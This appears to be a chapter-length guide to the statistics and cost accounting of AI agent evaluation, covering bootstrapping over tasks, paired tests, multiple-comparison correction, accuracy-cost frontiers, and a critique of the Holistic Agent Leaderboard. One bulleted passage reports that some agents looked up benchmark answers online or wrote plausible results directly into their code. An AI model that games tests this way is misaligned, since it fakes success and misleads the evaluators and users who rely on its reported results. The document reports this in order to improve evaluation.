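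Repeating the same tasks may or may not help. Let B be the variance in the agent's success rate between tasks, W the average variance between runs of the same task, and r the number of runs. Then

SE = √((B + W/r)/n).

The steady agent's variance is all between tasks, so running each task four times leaves the error at 7 points. The erratic agent's variance is all between runs of the same task, so four runs cut the error to 3.5 points. An evaluator who treated all 200 runs as independent would report 3.5 points for both agents.

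Zhang and colleagues avoid this mistake in *When Agents Fail* by using a task-cluster bootstrap. The evaluator draws 50 tasks at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each drawn task together. Calculating the score for thousands of these draws shows how much the score would vary with a different set of similar tasks.

### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can ignore the tasks on which they had the same result. Suppose a baseline solves 25 of 50 tasks and a new architecture solves 33. The new architecture gained nine tasks and lost one. If the two were equally good, each of those ten tasks would be a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is

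p = 2 × (1 + 10)/2¹⁰ = 22/1024 ≈ 0.02.

This is McNemar's exact test. Comparing the totals as if the agents had tried different tasks would give a p-value of about 0.10, so pairing makes the test much more sensitive. With several runs per agent, the evaluator can average the results for each task, take the difference between the agents, and bootstrap over tasks.

The result looks weaker if the evaluator made other comparisons. Four architectures form six pairs. If all four were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the nine-to-one result has the smallest p-value of the six, its corrected value is 0.13, and the evidence is no longer strong. An 11-to-1 split would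 still be below 0.05 after correction, at 0.04.

If the evaluator had named this comparison as the main test before the first run, the original 0.02 would need no correction. The correction guards against choosing a comparison afterwards because it looked best.

Choosing the best harness for each model involves the same kind of luck. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which crosses ten models with seven harnesses, chooses the harness on one set of tasks and measures the benefit on another. It also keeps tasks that share a grading template in the same set.

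A nonsignificant result, such as the gain from chain of thought in the October planning study, doesn't show that two agents are equal. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of about 12 points only half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

To argue that two agents are about equally good, the evaluator has to decide what size of difference would matter and show that the interval excludes differences that large. Liu and Han checked twelve differences this way on their larger set of tasks and could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight.

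### Drawing the accuracy-cost frontier

An architecture that solves two more tasks for ten times the money may be a worse choice, so evaluators should report cost as a second outcome. An *accuracy-cost frontier* shows the best accuracy available at each price. Here are four invented agents:

| Agent | Cost of the test | Tasks solved | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | $10 | 40% | Yes |
| X | $20 | 45% | No, a mixture of W and Y solves 50% for $20 |
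| Y | $30 | 60% | Yes |
| Z | $60 | 58% | No, Y costs less and solves more |

The evaluator plots accuracy against cost, adds a point at zero cost and zero accuracy for using no agent, and draws the upper convex hull as the frontier. The frontier can run straight from agent W to agent Y because a buyer could randomly split tasks between them. A buyer who must choose a single agent might still want X, so it helps to show the agents below the frontier too. The agents' positions are uncertain, so the evaluator redraws the frontier for each bootstrap sample to see which agents are reliably on it.

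This way of reporting owes much to Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*. In 2024 they tested three elaborate agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These agents debug their code, explore alternatives or reflect on their errors. The baselines were much simpler:

- *Retry* calls the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests.
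- *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Over five runs of each agent, the best of the elaborate designs was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The gains people had credited to planning and reflection could have come from extra attempts.

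The baselines needed example tests to determine when to stop, and an airline agent would not have these. The models were also much weaker than today's, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that elaborate designs might help on harder programming tasks. They recommended requiring a new architecture to beat simple retries that cost the same, and that recommendation still holds.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard measured

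Much of the same team then applied these ideas on a large scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web use, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. The team excluded one harness for leaking test examples, which left nine. Most benchmarks had a single harness, so the design was only partly crossed.

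Higher spending often brought no gain in accuracy. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its cost-accuracy frontier. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, among the cheapest, was on it for seven. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer left its accuracy the same or lower.

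The team also compared a general-purpose harness with harnesses built for particular benchmarks. The specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, though the general one was usually cheaper. But the general harness holds the top three places on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, according to the project's home page, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

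One of the paper's examples shows why crossing models with harnesses matters. On web tasks, the SeeAct harness with GPT-5 cost $171, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, and their accuracies were within about two points of each other. Kapoor and colleagues present the cost difference as an effect of the harness, but the model changed too, so these two figures can't show how much each contributed.

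A language model helped the team search the logs, and it found problems that the scores had hidden:

- In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code.
- Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. A plain accuracy score treats this like any other failure.
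- In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.
- A harness supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the test itself, which is why the team excluded it.

### The leaderboard's current state

The leaderboard is now mostly a record of 2025. Its home page lists 26,597 runs, and the team writes there that it has paused adding new models so it can work on reliability. According to Liu, the team archived the code repository in July 2026.

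Liu also found that many of the published costs are wrong. When one piece of software called a model through another, the leaderboard sometimes counted the call twice. Of the 134 runs with logs that Liu checked, 70 were listed at exactly double the correct cost and 46 at the correct cost. One airline entry showed $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99. The error affected only some agents, so it can move an agent on or off the frontier.

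The team confirmed this error and the grading problem described in the previous section, and added warnings dated 5 October. By 3 November it had not recalculated the costs. Doubling the cost on one side would not account for a ninefold difference, but readers shouldn't rely on differences of twofold or less.

Differences in accuracy also need careful interpretation. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* ranks 26 entries on 50 tasks, each from a single run. The leaders scored 56%, and several entries scored 44%, a gap of six tasks. Even if a leader solved every task that a 44% agent solved, plus six more, the paired test would give p = 0.03 before correction for the other comparisons.

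### Choosing a unit of cost

Calls, tokens and time each favour different designs, whether an evaluator uses them to report resource use or to limit it. A call may contain one short question or an entire book, so counting calls makes a design that puts a lot of text into each one look more efficient than it is.

Token totals can rank two agents in the wrong order by cost. Suppose a ReAct loop reads 100,000 tokens, 80,000 of them from the provider's cache at a tenth of the normal price, while a plan-first agent reads 40,000 uncached tokens. The loop reads two and a half times as much, but its input costs less, the equivalent of 28,000 uncached tokens. The airline leaderboard computes costs without this discount, which probably makes agents that reread their history look more expensive than they would be in use.

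The cost of running a harness also depends on the model. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive of the three harnesses cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. A harness that sends little text at each step can still use the most tokens if the model takes more steps.

The way a benchmark presents its tasks can distort cost comparisons. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, asks all the questions about a book at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared a model that reads the whole novel with a system that retrieves only the relevant passages. Retrieval cost half as much on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much when users asked one question at a time, because the first model had to reread the whole novel for each question.

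Elapsed time, which favours teams that work in parallel, is hard to measure in a large test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard didn't report it because running so many agents at once caused delays, such as those from providers' rate limits, that ordinary users wouldn't see. An evaluator who needs times can run a smaller sample under normal conditions, alternating between the agents.

As with limits, money is usually the fairest unit, and elapsed time matters more when the work is urgent. When paid staff wait for the agent, the evaluator can combine the two by adding the cost of their time to the cost of the agent. Five minutes of waiting costs $3 for an employee paid $36 an hour, so an agent that finishes five minutes sooner is the better choice even if it costs a dollar more.

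Because prices can change a lot (OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release), reports should also give token counts, so readers can apply current prices. They should also state any one-off cost of tuning. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, an agent with an optimised prompt became cheaper overall only after about 1,350 tasks.

### What a report must state

For others to compare a new agent with the ones in a report, the report needs to give:

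- the claim it makes, whether about models, architectures or complete systems;
- the exact model, its settings, the provider and the dates of the runs, since providers sometimes change a model without notice;
- the version of the harness, with its prompts, tools, permissions and limits, and how much tuning each design received;
- the version of the task set, the number of tasks, and any tasks left out, with reasons;
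- the result of every run on every task, so that readers can make paired comparisons;
- the grader's version, the share of each agent's runs that it graded, and its error rates for each agent;
- the number of runs that crashed, gave no answer or reached a limit;
- average success and, where consistency matters, pass^k, with the values of k and n;
- intervals that treat tasks as the unit, the number of comparisons made, and which of them the evaluator planned in advance;
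- new input, cached input and output tokens, the prices used, and elapsed time if it matters, including retries and failed runs, with each model call counted once.
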